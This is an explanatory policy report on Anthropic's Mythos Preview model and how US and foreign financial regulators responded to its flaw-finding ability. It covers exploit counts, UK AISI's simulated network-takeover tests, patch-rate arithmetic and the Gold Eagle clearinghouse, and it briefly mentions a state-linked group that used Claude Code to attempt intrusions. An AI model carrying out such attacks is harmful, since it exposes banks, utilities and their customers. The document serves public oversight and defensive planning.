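The most quoted number was that more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched on April 7. Most of the delay seems to have been on Anthropic's side, because human experts checked the most serious findings before the company reported them, and many software makers had probably not heard of their flaws yet. Officials could easily misread the figure as evidence that software makers had failed to act. It reflects how much faster a model can find flaws than people can check, report and repair them. A bank supervisor would learn from it that many patches were coming, but not which systems needed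 them.

The count of "thousands" of serious flaws depends largely on the model's own grading. Outside contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimate from this that the rest include over a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic sends its most severe findings to the reviewers first, so the 198 are unlikely to be a random sample, and agreement could be lower for the rest. The company conceded that outsiders would find some of its claims hard to verify. It promised to publish the details of each flaw within 135 days of reporting it, which meant by August 20 for a flaw reported on launch day.

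In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, where the previous model, Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws used in the test, and Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version of the browser. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the exploits as 181 usable attacks and mistakenly credits Mythos with finding the flaws. The Anthropic system card adds that the test left out the sandbox, a barrier that normally keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and that almost every successful run used the same two flaws. The result therefore shows that the model could turn a known flaw into an exploit very reliably, but not that it found 181 separate ways into a user's machine.

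None of the published examples came from a bank's own systems. Bloomberg cites the closest one, a browser attack that could let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

### The British test

The main independent check came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

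The model stood out much less on single tasks. It solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, a level no model could manage before April 2025. But UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* notes that its score of over 85% on the "apprentice" exercises was close to those of rival models such as GPT-5.4. The new model was better at completing long chains of steps, which a real break-in also requires.

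The simulation was easier to attack than a real network. The testers gave the model access and told it to attack, no defenders were watching, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The people invited to the Treasury were bankers, and large banks pay staff to watch their networks day and night. The test fits the office network of a small water utility much better than it fits JPMorgan's.

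Ten attempts is also a small sample, so with 3 successes the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the model was still improving when it reached the test's limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might do better.

Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial plant. The institute warned against reading much into this result, which might have reassured power and water companies, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never properly reached the industrial equipment. That caution proved justified in May, when a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on The Last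 Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result matters more because no model had finished that simulation before. Briefings given in April on the first set of results were out of date within about five weeks.

The system card also reports cyber tests by an outside tester, which Anthropic does not name. A corporate network was solved for the first time, but an industrial one was not. The results are so similar to the British ones that they may come from the same work, so it would be unsafe to count them as a second confirmation.

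### The worry about payment systems

In late June, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems had also helped to draw Treasury Secretary Bessent into the subject. Advanced AI models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would leave them unable to send money.

A Fedwire outage is a different danger from a break-in at one bank, because a bank that has patched every machine it owns would still be unable to pay anyone. The Fed's emergency loans would not help much, since a bank that borrows still needs a working system to pass the money on. Only the Fed can repair Fedwire, so the banks depended for that repair on one of the two officials who were warning them. On April 7 the officials may partly have been repeating the bankers' own fears to them.

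The report appeared more than eleven weeks after the meeting. In the remarks that Reuters and PYMNTS quoted in April, Hassett and the Treasury's spokesperson talked about cyber risks and AI in general, not about payment systems. Anthropic did not claim to have found a flaw in Fedwire. Mueller describes a fear about what such a model might do, and one can take that fear seriously without evidence that Fedwire was about to fail.

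### Whether the alarm was overstated

Anthropic had obvious reasons to make its model sound formidable. It was selling the model as the defence against the danger it described, and the government was reportedly urging banks to use it. The company was also in court with the Pentagon, and having a product that the rest of the government wanted could only help. Schneier on Security called the launch material "a barrage of hair-raising anecdotes". On April 21, at the confirmation hearing for Kevin Warsh, the nominee to succeed Powell, Senator John Kennedy warned of "hype by people who want to sell stock and an IPO" in the industry. FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026) makes clear that he was talking about productivity, not hacking.

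Headlines and a senator's later remarks added to the drama. Headlines had Bessent "summoning" the bankers, but most of them were already in Washington, and he later told Fox News that the meeting had been "less dramatic" than it seemed (Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*). In June, Senator Mark Warner told the Senate Banking Committee that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified" systems during a test. SecurityWeek published a milder account from an unnamed official, in which the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies. That did not mean that it had exploited them in that time.

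People with no wish to help Anthropic took the model seriously, which counts against the charge of self-interest. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the White House was negotiating to use the model inside the government while other officials were trying to blacklist the company, and even officials who disliked the company accepted that its tools mattered for national security. This is decent evidence that the concern was sincere, but weaker evidence that the claims were accurate, because a cautious official would want to examine such a model even if Anthropic had only a one-in-five chance of being right. Governments therefore wanted their own check, which is how the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains UK AISI's involvement.

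The software makers provide better evidence. By Anthropic's count, the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. That figure deserves some caution because Anthropic chose the partners and published the count itself. But patches are public and cost money to produce, so these companies are unlikely to fix nonexistent flaws just to flatter a supplier. Anthropic pointed out that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own patch numbers to keep growing for some time.

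The scepticism is better founded about the danger to large banks than about the model's ability to find flaws. A patched flaw in a firewall is good evidence that the model can find such flaws, but nobody has publicly shown that it could get through a large bank's defences while the bank's security staff were trying to stop it. Bessent's case did not rest on Mythos alone, since he told Fox News that there had been a "step change" in one company's model and that others would follow. By April 28 OpenAI had also briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on a cyber-capable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). This was one of the first such briefings for Congress, three weeks after the bankers were briefed.

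## What advance notice lets regulators and operators do

Bessent and Powell warned bank chiefs at a meeting on April 7. The warning could make a bank safer only if its staff then changed a system, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the officials could tell them which system to change.

Advance notice gives operators time to repair software before attackers get a comparable model. Supervisors can prepare for attacks that succeed anyway by checking that banks have working backups and know how they would borrow if they lost a payment system for a day. Officials can also ask a testing institute to check the developer's claims, or argue over who should get the model first. An afternoon's conversation is enough to start most of this, but repair takes much longer because someone has to find the particular flaw, write a patch and install it on every affected machine.

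### From a general alert to a repaired system

According to Bloomberg, officials called the April meeting to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Banks can take only general precautions in response to a general alert like this. In May Anthropic advised companies to install patches faster, tighten the default settings on their networks, require more than a password at login and keep full logs, though it admitted that this advice was not new. Well-run banks were already doing these things, so the alert mostly helped their heads of security win budget disputes. Still, such measures work even against flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker who gets in through an unknown flaw in a web server may still need a second login to reach the payment system.

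A supervisor can also respond to an alert by asking each bank for a list of the software it depends on. A bank that takes two weeks to produce the list would face the same delay when it needed to install an urgent patch.

Technical details of a flaw are most useful to whoever can fix the code, and bank supervisors cannot fix a browser like Chrome. In October Anthropic described how an unreleased Claude model had combined flaws in Chrome, Safari, Android and Windows into working attacks. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that Google patched 62 flaws in Chrome after Anthropic's private reports, and that Apple and Microsoft also issued fixes.

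An operator that knows about an unpatched flaw can sometimes switch off the affected feature or disconnect the machine. But operators usually hear about flaws after vendors do, to limit leaks. CISA passes reports of flaws to vendors and, before publishing, considers how long customers will need to test and install a patch. If a vendor does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Operators could then learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers, with no patch to install.

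Once a patch exists, a regulator can give operators an instruction they can follow. On October 30 CISA added two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure to its list of flaws that attackers are using. The software lets staff log in to an office network from outside. Federal civilian agencies had three days to deal with one flaw and two weeks for the other (Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026)). The deadlines did not bind banks or utilities. CISA also told the agencies to look for signs of a break-in, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The attackers had also found a way past Ivanti's own tool for detecting tampering.

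An operator that can use the model does not have to wait for a vendor's warning. Banks write a lot of their own software, and outside researchers rarely see it. According to Anthropic, the internet company Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Companies can also repair their own code without asking anyone. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A power company that buys its control equipment might use the model to find a flaw in it, but would still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

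This use requires access to the model. The October access scheme has a tier for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic vets the members together with the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

### How much a month's notice achieves

Suppose a patch for a flaw exists and operators install it on half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *m* days. After *L* days' notice, the share still open to attack is 2^(−L/m).

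| Days to patch half of the remaining systems | Open after 30 days | After 90 days | After 120 days | After 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 43 | 62% | 23% | 14% | 3% |
| 60 | 71% | 35% | 25% | 9% |

If operators patch at the slow pace, most systems are still unpatched after a month's notice. Extending the notice to 90 days halves the unpatched share. Patching four times as fast cuts it by more than half with only a month's notice.

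The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the patch exists on the first day, that operators know they need it, and that they install it at a constant pace. Anthropic reports that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. If the notice begins when the vendor learns of the flaw, 30 days' notice leaves 16 days for installation. The share of systems still unpatched then rises from 71% to 83% at the slow pace and from 25% to 48% at the fast one. The formula also weights all systems equally, although one unpatched payment system matters more than a thousand office laptops.

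The middle row uses a measured figure. Verizon's 2026 data breach report put the median time to fully patch a flaw that attackers were known to be using at 43 days, up from 32, as cited in GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). But Verizon also found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, so the median presumably covers only finished repairs. In that case, about 13% of the flaws had been fixed after 43 days, rather than half, and the table is too optimistic. Companies also have a stronger reason to fix these flaws than any others.

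Patching may also stall, as it did after the DNS repair of 2008. More notice does little for a machine that nobody is maintaining.

### The repairs that Glasswing has produced

By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thought it was missing some unannounced repairs. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. Counting flaws of every severity, the company had reported 1,596 and knew of 97 patches, according to the dashboard quoted by Openwall (2026).

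The later repair rates depend heavily on the denominator. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 repairs among 37,966 findings in November, or about 0.6%. That rate makes the maintainers look much worse than they are, because they cannot fix flaws they have not been told about. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that two months earlier, fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's own figure at the end of November was 629 patched out of 5,087, or 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is up from 6% in May, if the two totals count the same thing.

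A supervisor who relies on the model's own severity ratings to plan for thousands of emergencies would probably plan for too many. Garrity compared the ratings in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Among the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. In April, Anthropic's contractors had agreed with the model far more often. Garrity also pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, while the ledger showed 202. He works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can check the discrepancy.

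The partners' results are larger and harder to check. They found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA. By October, there were more than 9,300 patches, based on data from only 33 organisations (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026)). One patch can fix several flaws, so these figures do not give a repair rate. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained in June that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it on the details. The company has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but that reason does not apply to its totals, which should agree with each other.

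All these figures count patches that vendors or maintainers have written. The delay in the table comes afterwards, when operators install them.

### How soon other models catch up

Operators have to finish patching before attackers get a model comparable to the new one. They can keep patching after its release, particularly if the first users are chosen partners. In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. An attacker can run an open-weight model on private machines, where no company can watch for misuse or cut off access.

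The estimate of four to seven months roughly matches the 120 and 210 days in the table. If half of the remaining systems are patched every 60 days, 25% are still unpatched after four months and 9% after seven. Counting from April 7, the period ended between early August and early November, and in November most of the flaws in Anthropic's open-source ledger still had no recorded repair. The estimate is an average lag on test tasks, so a downloadable model may not be able to do everything Mythos Preview could do by then, but it gives regulators a rough planning period that runs whether or not they have been briefed.

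Operators probably had no head start on some flaws. Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Anthropic disagrees, but concedes that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and are worse at exploiting them. The British tests support Anthropic's view that Mythos is better at carrying out attacks, since Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated company network. An operator may therefore have several months before openly available models can carry out a long attack by themselves, but much less time before somebody finds an ordinary bug in its web server.

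Anthropic has shortened its publication deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws that it reports from January 2027 onward, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same bug, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The ledger contains some evidence of rediscovery. Of the findings Anthropic had disclosed by September, 18 had a patch before Anthropic reported them. By November, VulnCheck counted about 1,654 duplicates, though some of these may be flaws that Anthropic's own models reported twice. Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic, which is mildly reassuring, although victims do not always notice an attack.

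The new policy makes an exception for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, where Anthropic will agree with the vendor on a timetable for disclosing a flaw. But Anthropic can only promise that it won't disclose the flaw early itself. If a rival's model finds the same flaw in the second month, operators are exposed for the rest of the agreed period.

### Warning the banks without having the model

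The Treasury did not have access to the model when it warned the banks about it. Semafor reported that in the week after the April 7 meeting, the Treasury was seeking access to look for vulnerabilities. No public account gives a date when it got access.

The Federal Reserve waited longer, and had gone at least three months without access to Mythos Preview, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. At a hearing on July 15, Kevin Warsh, by then the Fed's chairman, told Senator Jack Reed that he had been asking for access to a range of new models for the Fed and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. Anthropic had added more than 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June. The Fed declined to comment to CNBC, which could not establish whether the Fed had gained access after the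 hearing.

The Fed had warned banks about the model and told them to search their systems for flaws, but it could not use the model to search its own. CNBC concluded that the gap had left the Fed vulnerable, which is truer of some systems than others. The Fed could install the patches that Microsoft and other suppliers wrote with the model's help, and Warsh did not suggest in his testimony that anyone had stopped it from using weaker models. But suppliers' patches do not cover software the Fed writes itself, and outsiders are unlikely to have seen that code. The Fedwire services, which had worried the banks, probably use such software.

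Supervision also suffers when regulators don't know which banks have access to a model. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. When Representative Bill Foster asked bank regulators in June which banks had Mythos, or how many, they declined to give details (Punchbowl News' *Regulators dodge Qs on megabanks, Mythos*). They may have known and kept it confidential, but if they did not know, they could not tell which banks were relying on general precautions alone.

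At another House hearing, on December 1, Bowman said the Fed worked closely with banks to understand how they used AI to find and patch flaws. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* does not mention the Fed having Mythos itself. A week earlier, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau had taken some systems offline after an intruder got into them. There is no public evidence that an AI model helped the intruder, or that Mythos would have found the weakness first.

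### The Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle

President Trump's June 2 order told the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central point that receives reports of flaws and coordinates their repair. The final order allowed 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, which made the deadline July 2, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 12 days after the deadline. Officials described it as already working, so the Treasury may have formed it on time, but the White House (2026) gave no starting date.

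Gold Eagle is meant to reduce several delays between finding a flaw and repairing it. It should stop two organisations from paying to scan the same program, and check that reported flaws are real. A team of government and industry engineers then decides which flaws to fix first and works on repairs, as an official explained in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official also said that models such as Mythos would help search for flaws, which would give the Treasury's programme some use of Mythos even if the department had no access of its own. In July, staff were still building a way to send out details of flaws without leaks.

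The reports go through VINCE, an existing platform from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The institute also houses the CERT Coordination Center, which contacted the DNS vendors in 2008. In August, CISA and the Treasury released a tool for VINCE that takes in, validates and deduplicates reports, according to ExecutiveGov. This is a sensible place to start, since human checking is the slowest step in Anthropic's own process. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, expects small operators such as local governments, which cannot investigate each new flaw themselves, to benefit most (GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*).

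Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make them. At launch, the administration had not said who would run it daily or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Companies have reason to ask about data protection, because a collection of unpatched flaws in American infrastructure would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Companies also worry about their legal position. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO that it was unclear what protection a company would have after reporting a flaw in its own product, especially one without a fix.

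Gold Eagle's legal basis was uncertain too. A senior official said in July that the programme depended on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in September, and would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Companies also have private alternatives. Cybersecurity Dive lists the Linux Foundation's Akrites, which Anthropic and Microsoft support, and Athena, whose partners include Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. If a company reported the same flaw to all three programmes, somebody would have to remove the duplicates.

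Senator Mark Warner objected to the order's voluntary design the day after Trump signed it. He told Bessent that the design would put the banking system at risk, and Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026)). A duty to report flaws would bring in more reports, but so far there have been too few people to check the reports and fix the flaws.

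No public count of the flaws that Gold Eagle has received, validated or helped to repair has come to light. The White House announcement promised patching at unprecedented speed and scale but gave no figure. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered such promises overblown, though they thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would help a water utility with one technician and a hundred pending updates, although the technician would still need a night when the pumps could be off to install them.

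## Central banks and finance ministries outside the United States

Most central bankers and finance ministers outside the United States seem to have heard about Mythos Preview from the news, after American companies had already been using it for weeks. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, said at Columbia University in April that events in the Gulf had looked like the latest challenge. Then people woke up, on what he thought was the previous Friday, to the news that Anthropic might be able to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He probably meant April 10, the day after Bloomberg reported the warning to American bank chiefs. Reuters quoted the remark in *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*.

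The governor probably would not have put it that way after a briefing in March. Others in the British government may have known sooner. Anthropic thanked unnamed government organisations for testing the model before the launch, and UK AISI, which later published its own results, could have been one of them. If so, the governor had apparently not heard what the institute knew.

### The April meetings in Washington

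In the week after the announcement, finance ministers and central bank governors came to Washington for the spring meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Most had expected to discuss the conflict in the Middle East, government debt and private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Many wanted to talk only about the new model, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Dan Katz, the IMF's deputy head and a former chief of staff to Bessent, thought the subject would be essential to the international agenda for the next few months.

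Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), praised Anthropic as a responsible company that had realised its product could do harm in the wrong hands. She thought the world lacked a "governance framework" for such cases and wanted officials to work on one. The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area and can press them to improve their defences, but it has no say over when an American company releases a model or who receives it first. Bailey was less sure about the timing of any rules. He said regulators who acted too early could miss the target and distort the technology's development, while those who waited too long could see things get out of control.

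The visitors also discovered how unevenly Anthropic had spread access. The heads of Morgan Stanley and BNY confirmed that week that their banks were trying the model, which put on record part of what unnamed sources had told reporters about the big American banks. Executives at a large European bank and a European financial infrastructure company had not been able to try it. The banker said the danger was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know. Some European regulators, who also lacked access, complained that they had been left in the dark. They could read what Anthropic had published, but they couldn't learn from it what the model would find in European banks' software.

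François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU banks, said his organisation was still considering "what is the right answer". He added that it had already been hiring cybersecurity specialists and had gained the power to supervise important IT suppliers to EU banks. That power may be more useful here than any power over the banks themselves, since one supplier's patch can protect hundreds of customers.

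The Financial Stability Board (FSB) tried to make up for the lack of information by pooling what its members knew. Its representatives discussed Mythos on April 15, amid concern that financial systems outside the United States were at a disadvantage. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, promised that the FSB would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*.

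The members probably had little information to share. Neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve appears to have had the model that week, so even the best-informed members could pass on little more than what Anthropic had told the US government. Macklem said that no attack or crisis was under way, but that the speed at which attackers might find and use flaws made it especially important to have a mature cybersecurity programme.

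### Whether Anthropic briefed the FSB

On May 18, almost six weeks after the launch, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to brief FSB members at Bailey's request. The briefing would cover the model's capabilities and the weaknesses it had found in the global financial system's cyber defences. The newspaper cited two unnamed people who knew of the plan. According to The Irish Times, Anthropic and the FSB declined to discuss their recent contacts, and Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report.

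No public confirmation that the briefing took place has come to light. One natural occasion for it was the FSB Plenary's meeting in London on June 1, two weeks later. The Financial Stability Board's (2026) account of that meeting lists "the unveiling of powerful frontier AI models" among the developments that worried members but does not mention Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that there was no briefing, because an official summary need not name guests and the FSB had already refused to discuss the matter. Anthropic could also have briefed the members by video on another day.

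The FSB's later work is easier to follow, though none of it requires inside knowledge of Mythos. On June 10 it published a draft list of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI. They cover how boards oversee the use of AI, how staff choose and monitor models, and how firms manage AI-related cyber risk, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore who led the FSB's AI group, linked the list to recent frontier models. She said their progress showed how quickly the technology was changing, as quoted in RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026).

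The United States had asked for the list as president of the G20 that year. The list deals mainly with banks' own use of AI. Attackers' use of AI against banks is a separate problem, and even a bank that uses no AI needs to patch its web servers to guard against it.

In a letter dated August 28 to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Bailey asked countries to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" as a priority. He also wanted financial firms to be able to recover from attacks and to make sure their main technology suppliers could do the same. The Financial Stability Board (2026) added that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate. Many countries had no rules for deploying frontier AI models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

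Bailey addressed all of the G20, but very few of its members have a company that could release a model like Mythos. His request therefore mattered most to the United States, which was hosting the ministers in North Carolina that week, and to China. Finance ministers were also an indirect route to the developers, since the most they could do was pass the request on to colleagues at home.

AI will stay on the FSB's agenda as one of its priorities for 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

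### What the authorities asked of banks

The Financial Times reported in May that Britain's Treasury and financial regulators, chiefly the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, had urged banks and other City of London firms to take "active steps" against faster and more disruptive attacks using frontier AI. Authorities in several countries had meanwhile told banks to check their security and install patches more quickly, which is much the same general advice that American banks had received.

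At the June Plenary, FSB members agreed that patching was important but thought it could add to the problems if banks rushed it or did it badly. A patch can stop one program from working with another, and a bank that installs one on a payment system without testing it first may cause the outage it was trying to prevent, leaving customers unable to make payments.

The two pieces of advice are compatible, but following both is demanding because a bank has to test patches more quickly and also be able to undo a bad one. Seers, writing for Reuters at the end of August, reported that regulators feared testing and recovery might not keep up with faster patching. Large banks can keep a copy of their main systems for trying out patches. A small lender that rents its software relies on the supplier to test a patch and decide when to install it, so Bailey's emphasis on suppliers is probably more useful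 to it than any call to patch faster.

The Bank of England had become more pessimistic by the end of the year. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Bank wrote that frontier AI was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It singled out progress in open-weight models and in AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. After recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, the Bank also warned financial firms against relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Banks can follow this advice without knowing anything about a particular model, although changing cloud providers takes years.

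The European Commission got its information directly from Anthropic. The company had received many requests from around the world for access to Mythos or an explanation of what it could do. By mid-May it had agreed to give "high-level briefings" to some organisations outside the United States, including the Commission. The phrase could mean that the briefings were for senior people, that they were general, or both. Although the Commission does not supervise individual banks, it had a reason for interest that the ECB did not, because it enforces the EU's AI Act, which puts legal duties on developers.

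### Why so few foreign organisations had the model

A briefing mattered more to foreign authorities because most could not expect to use the model. In May, only the original partners, most of them American, had access, and Anthropic had reportedly agreed to the White House's request not to distribute the model more widely. The company had its own reasons for caution, so it is hard to say how many foreign banks would have received the model without the request.

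Access grew in June, when Anthropic added more than 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) describes a growing list of financial firms with Mythos and regulators who wanted to know more about such models. The US government then went much further than its earlier request, issuing a directive to Anthropic ten days after the president's order of June 2, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI. This appears to be the measure that Bloomberg later described as a block on releasing Anthropic's latest models to any foreign national. Taken literally, such a rule would shut out a Canadian engineer at an American bank as well as the Bank of Canada. Seers wrote that the government had restricted Mythos to US nationals "at one point", which suggests that the block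 was no longer in force by the end of August.

The US government still had influence over the partner list. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report in which two unnamed people said that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed the administration's approval to admit organisations to their cybersecurity programmes. The White House called participation voluntary. If the two sources are right, a European bank that wanted the model had to convince the American government as well as the developer, and its own supervisor could do little to help.

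### How widely to share a warning

The IMF argued in May for sharing more. Its officials wrote in a blog post quoted by the Financial Times that "cyber risk does not respect borders" and that the new models could turn it into a "macro-financial shock", meaning one that harms the whole economy. Banks in different countries use the same operating systems and send each other payments. An attacker who cannot get into a well-defended bank in New York can try a smaller one elsewhere that exchanges payments with it. The officials thought emerging and developing countries could be disproportionately exposed, because they often have less money for security and attackers look for weak defences.

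The damage could spread back to the countries that had not shared the warning. For example, if thieves take over the payment system of a small central bank, they can send fraudulent instructions to the large foreign banks where it keeps its reserves. Those instructions may look genuine even if the large banks have patched all their own machines.

A briefing for the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would not by itself reach the countries the IMF was worried about. The FSB has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups. Those groups could pass on a general warning, but a poor country's central bank would hear it third-hand, and many countries are neither members nor consulted. Patches reach these countries more easily, since a software company usually offers the same update to all its customers. A bank in a poor country may get the patch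 on the same day as JPMorgan but lack the staff to install it. The IMF's argument therefore supports help with patching at least as strongly as it supports earlier briefings.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave the main reason for keeping Mythos itself from most organisations. In his view, quoted in Mint, someone could use it to exploit flaws automatically and on a huge scale, and even the most technically sophisticated organisations could not patch in time. Each new user adds more accounts that a thief could steal. Graham also mentioned a worry inside the company that partners might find more flaws than they could handle. A small central bank with four security engineers would reach that point quickly.

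This is a strong argument against giving the model to every central bank that asks for it, but a much weaker one against telling them what the model can do, as long as the briefing leaves out unpatched flaws.

Unpatched flaws are an awkward subject for the FSB because China is a member. If Anthropic had named the flaws in banking software at the meeting, officials from rival governments would have learned of them. There is some basis for concern. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its product Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including financial institutions. The group succeeded in a few cases. Nothing connects Chinese financial regulators with that campaign, but a regulator may have to pass on what it learns. American senators raised the same concern in 2018 about Intel's customers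 in China.

China would still be a serious omission. Its banks make payments to the rest of the world, and its AI companies publish the weights of capable models. A warning system without China would give the FSB no notice of those models. Bailey said in November that countries needed to cooperate more, especially with China, on testing models before and after release, Milliken and Seers reported.

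Anthropic could have avoided the problem by describing the model's abilities to all FSB members and sharing details of unpatched flaws only with the companies that could fix them. But members could already read about the abilities in Anthropic's April 7 technical post, so a briefing limited to that subject might have told them little. It would have been more useful to tell every member, without naming products, how many serious flaws Anthropic had found in the kinds of software that banks use for payments and roughly when to expect patches. Those figures would help supervisors plan staff and testing time while revealing very little to a spy.

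Secrecy also loses its value as open models catch up. According to Figueiredo, Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, thought in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. Once they catch up, attackers would have comparable tools, and a central bank that had no warning in April would have had less time to prepare than its American counterparts.

### The American request to test first

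Britain was better placed than other countries because the UK AI Security Institute had voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. The White House put those agreements in doubt in September 2026. Politico reported on September 24 that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them (relayed in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

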